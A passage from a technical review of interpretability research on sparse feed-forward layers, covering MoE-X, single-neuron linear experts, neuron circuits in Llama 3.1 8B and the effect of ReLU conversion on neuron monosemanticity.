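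The MoE-X design has eight wide experts, two of which run for each token. It makes two changes to an ordinary mixture of experts. The first is using ReLU inside the experts, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096.

The second is a router that favours the experts with the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons would mean running every expert, so the router estimates their share from the experts' weights. If an expert's input weights for coordinate $i$ of the token follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the share of neurons with positive inputs is

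$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \mu_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the same function as in GELU. A ratio of −1 gives 16% and a ratio of 0 gives 50%, so the router prefers an expert with a ratio of −1. Training can raise an expert's routing weight by changing the expert's own weights so that fewer of its neurons fire. This creates a pressure towards sparsity even though the loss contains no penalty for activation.

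All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, first and second matrices | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of eight experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
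| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

PEER and Monet scored below the ordinary dense model on both measures, so having many very small experts isn't enough to make units clearer. Yang and colleagues suspect the grid is the cause, because experts in the same row or column share part of their score and can't specialise independently.

Most of MoE-X's advantage over the ordinary mixture came from ReLU. Reconstruction was 0.829 with ReLU and a standard router, but 0.740 with GELU and the new router. Coverage hardly changed in any combination.

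The advantage of both mixtures over the dense model is harder to interpret because coverage, like the probes of Herbst and colleagues, uses only the best neuron for each property. The mixtures had 16,384 candidate neurons per layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model.

Evidence from image classifiers is more favourable to small experts. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) measured how many image classes a model classified less accurately without a given expert. With 32 experts, one handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, the average expert came steadily closer to affecting a single class. This average excludes experts whose removal made no difference. Classifying images into a fixed list of classes also involves far fewer distinctions than predicting text.

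Yang and colleagues also tested MoE-X on ordinary text with a fairer measure. They chose 1,000 units at random, which removes the advantage of having more neurons to search, and tested automatically generated descriptions of them on passages covering the full range from weak to strong activation. The small MoE-X matched sparse autoencoder features from a small GPT-2 model. A medium-sized MoE-X did better, but it was also larger than the GPT-2 model.

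Whether MoE-X loses quality depends on its size and the model it is compared with. On web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, which was better than GPT-2's 22.83 but worse than the 18.36 of an ordinary mixture of experts. The medium MoE-X was slightly better than the ordinary mixture, with 14.78 compared with 15.43. Both MoE-X and the ordinary mixture used more parameters per token than GPT-2.

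### Experts without an activation function

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, also reduces each expert to a single neuron, but removes the activation function. Each neuron has an input vector and an output vector, and the layer adds up the contributions of the selected neurons:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,\big(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x\big)\,w^{\text{out}}_i$$

Suppose a neuron has the input vector (1, 0), the output vector (0, 2) and a gate score of 0.5. For the token (3, 1), the dot product with the input vector is 3, so the neuron adds 3 × 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 3) to the layer's output. The whole layer is a linear map when the gate scores are fixed, but the scores also depend on the token. Doubling the layer's input doubles both the scores and the dot products, so the output quadruples.

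In this layer, only the gate makes individual neurons privileged. If two linear neurons shared a gate score, rotating their coordinates would not change the output, so by the symmetry test neither would be privileged. Giving each neuron its own score prevents this. The gate also determines which neurons the program runs, so the amount of computation depends on how many of these privileged units are active. But the neurons would be just as privileged if the program computed all of them and multiplied most by zero.

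The gate uses a grid like PEER's, but its scoring network is smaller and needs less computation. In the published configuration, the largest model has about 4 billion parameters and 160,000 neurons per layer, split into 16 groups. The gate selects eight neurons from each group, for a total of 128, or 0.08% of the layer. Choosing them takes about 524,000 multiplications, more than twice the 229,000 needed to run them.

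Schug compared this design with dense GELU and SwiGLU layers, a mixture of 16 large experts, and PEER. Schug trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets, up to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and compared the best of each kind at each budget. The linear neurons were competitive at every budget. Mixtures of experts in general did better than dense layers because they could have more parameters for the same computation.

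Adding an activation function made the model worse. With 1.2 billion parameters and the largest budget, perplexity was 18.19 without one, 20.64 with SiLU, 20.84 with GELU and 21.09 with ReLU. One likely reason is that, under these functions, a selected neuron with a negative input contributes little or nothing but still takes up one of only 128 places. Replacing the gate with PEER's router made little difference, with a perplexity of 18.30.

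These budgets are very small by current standards, and they are measured in operations rather than time. Schug acknowledges that current hardware favours dense computation, so the model might not train faster. Still, the comparison shows that a language model can do well when selection is the only source of nonlinearity in its feed-forward layers.

### What the selected neurons have in common

For the interpretability study, Schug trained a much smaller, four-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Schug treated all the neurons selected for a token as one circuit and used their gate scores to measure how similar two circuits are.

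Circuits for punctuation marks formed clusters, as did those for forms of "to be". After the second layer, circuits for characters' names were close to those for pronouns, which suggests that the model was responding to a word's role in the sentence. Schug also took a new sentence about a dog named Max with a red collar and searched other stories for the most similar circuits in the third layer. The closest matches for "dog" included circuits for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and those for "Max" were mostly circuits for other names. The closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with the word.

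Schug then tested whether the choice of neurons affects what the model knows. In prompts such as "The turtle was", Schug replaced the gate scores with those from a prompt with a different noun and let the rest of the computation run normally. The measure is 0 if the swap has no effect and 1 if it changes the preference between two adjectives, such as "slow" and "fast", as much as changing the whole prompt does. If the original prompt favours "slow" by 4 points, the other prompt favours "fast" by 4, and the swap reduces the lead of "slow" to 2, the effect is 0.25. The effects were moderate. They were larger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at the last word, and much larger when the swap covered all the layers.

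These results are about sets of neurons, and Schug gives no score for how many meanings a single neuron has. A neuron could have a different role in each set, like the two units that together mean "bird". The grid also makes neurons that share a row or column more likely to run together, so some groups may reflect how the gate searches rather than what the neurons do.

### Small circuits in an ordinary dense model

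Useful neurons don't require conditional computation. Arora and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits that match verbs to their subjects, and compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They tested each circuit by first replacing all the units outside it with their average values, to see whether the model still preferred the right verb. Then they replaced only the circuit's units, to see whether the preference disappeared.

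A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. This result depended on the method of finding the circuit, since neurons had done somewhat worse than the autoencoder features under an older way of estimating each unit's importance.

In a second study, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' search found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the value of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

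Llama 3.1 8B computes all its neurons, even the inactive ones, so neurons can be good units for explaining a task even when their inactivity saves no computation. Testing whether such a saving would make them better units would require comparing the model with a similar one trained to skip neurons.

A neuron in a small circuit may still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron could belong to a small circuit for Korean grammar and also contribute to unrelated computations.

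### Does ReLU conversion make neurons more monosemantic?

Mirzadeh and colleagues measured how conversion affects accuracy, sparsity and computation, as did the ProSparse and TurboSparse papers, but none of them measured how it affects the meanings of neurons. The closest evidence, Yang and colleagues' comparison of chess models with different activation functions, is mixed. In the main comparison, the dense ReLU model scored lower than the GELU model on both measures of interpretability, coverage and reconstruction. In a preliminary study, making activations sparser with ReLU or a fixed quota of active neurons usually improved coverage, though the sparsest models weren't always the best. Inside experts, ReLU greatly improved reconstruction, while coverage fell slightly with the standard router and rose slightly with the new one.

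Conversion might have a smaller effect than training with ReLU from the start, because the neurons learned their roles before the conversion. It would remove many weak responses, which could make a neuron look cleaner. But if a neuron responds strongly to two unrelated features, both responses could survive.

A direct test would compare three versions of one model: the original, one converted to ReLU, and one given the same extra training but with its original activation function. Researchers could describe the same randomly chosen neurons in each version and test the descriptions on strong and weak activations. The third version would separate the effect of ReLU from that of the extra training.
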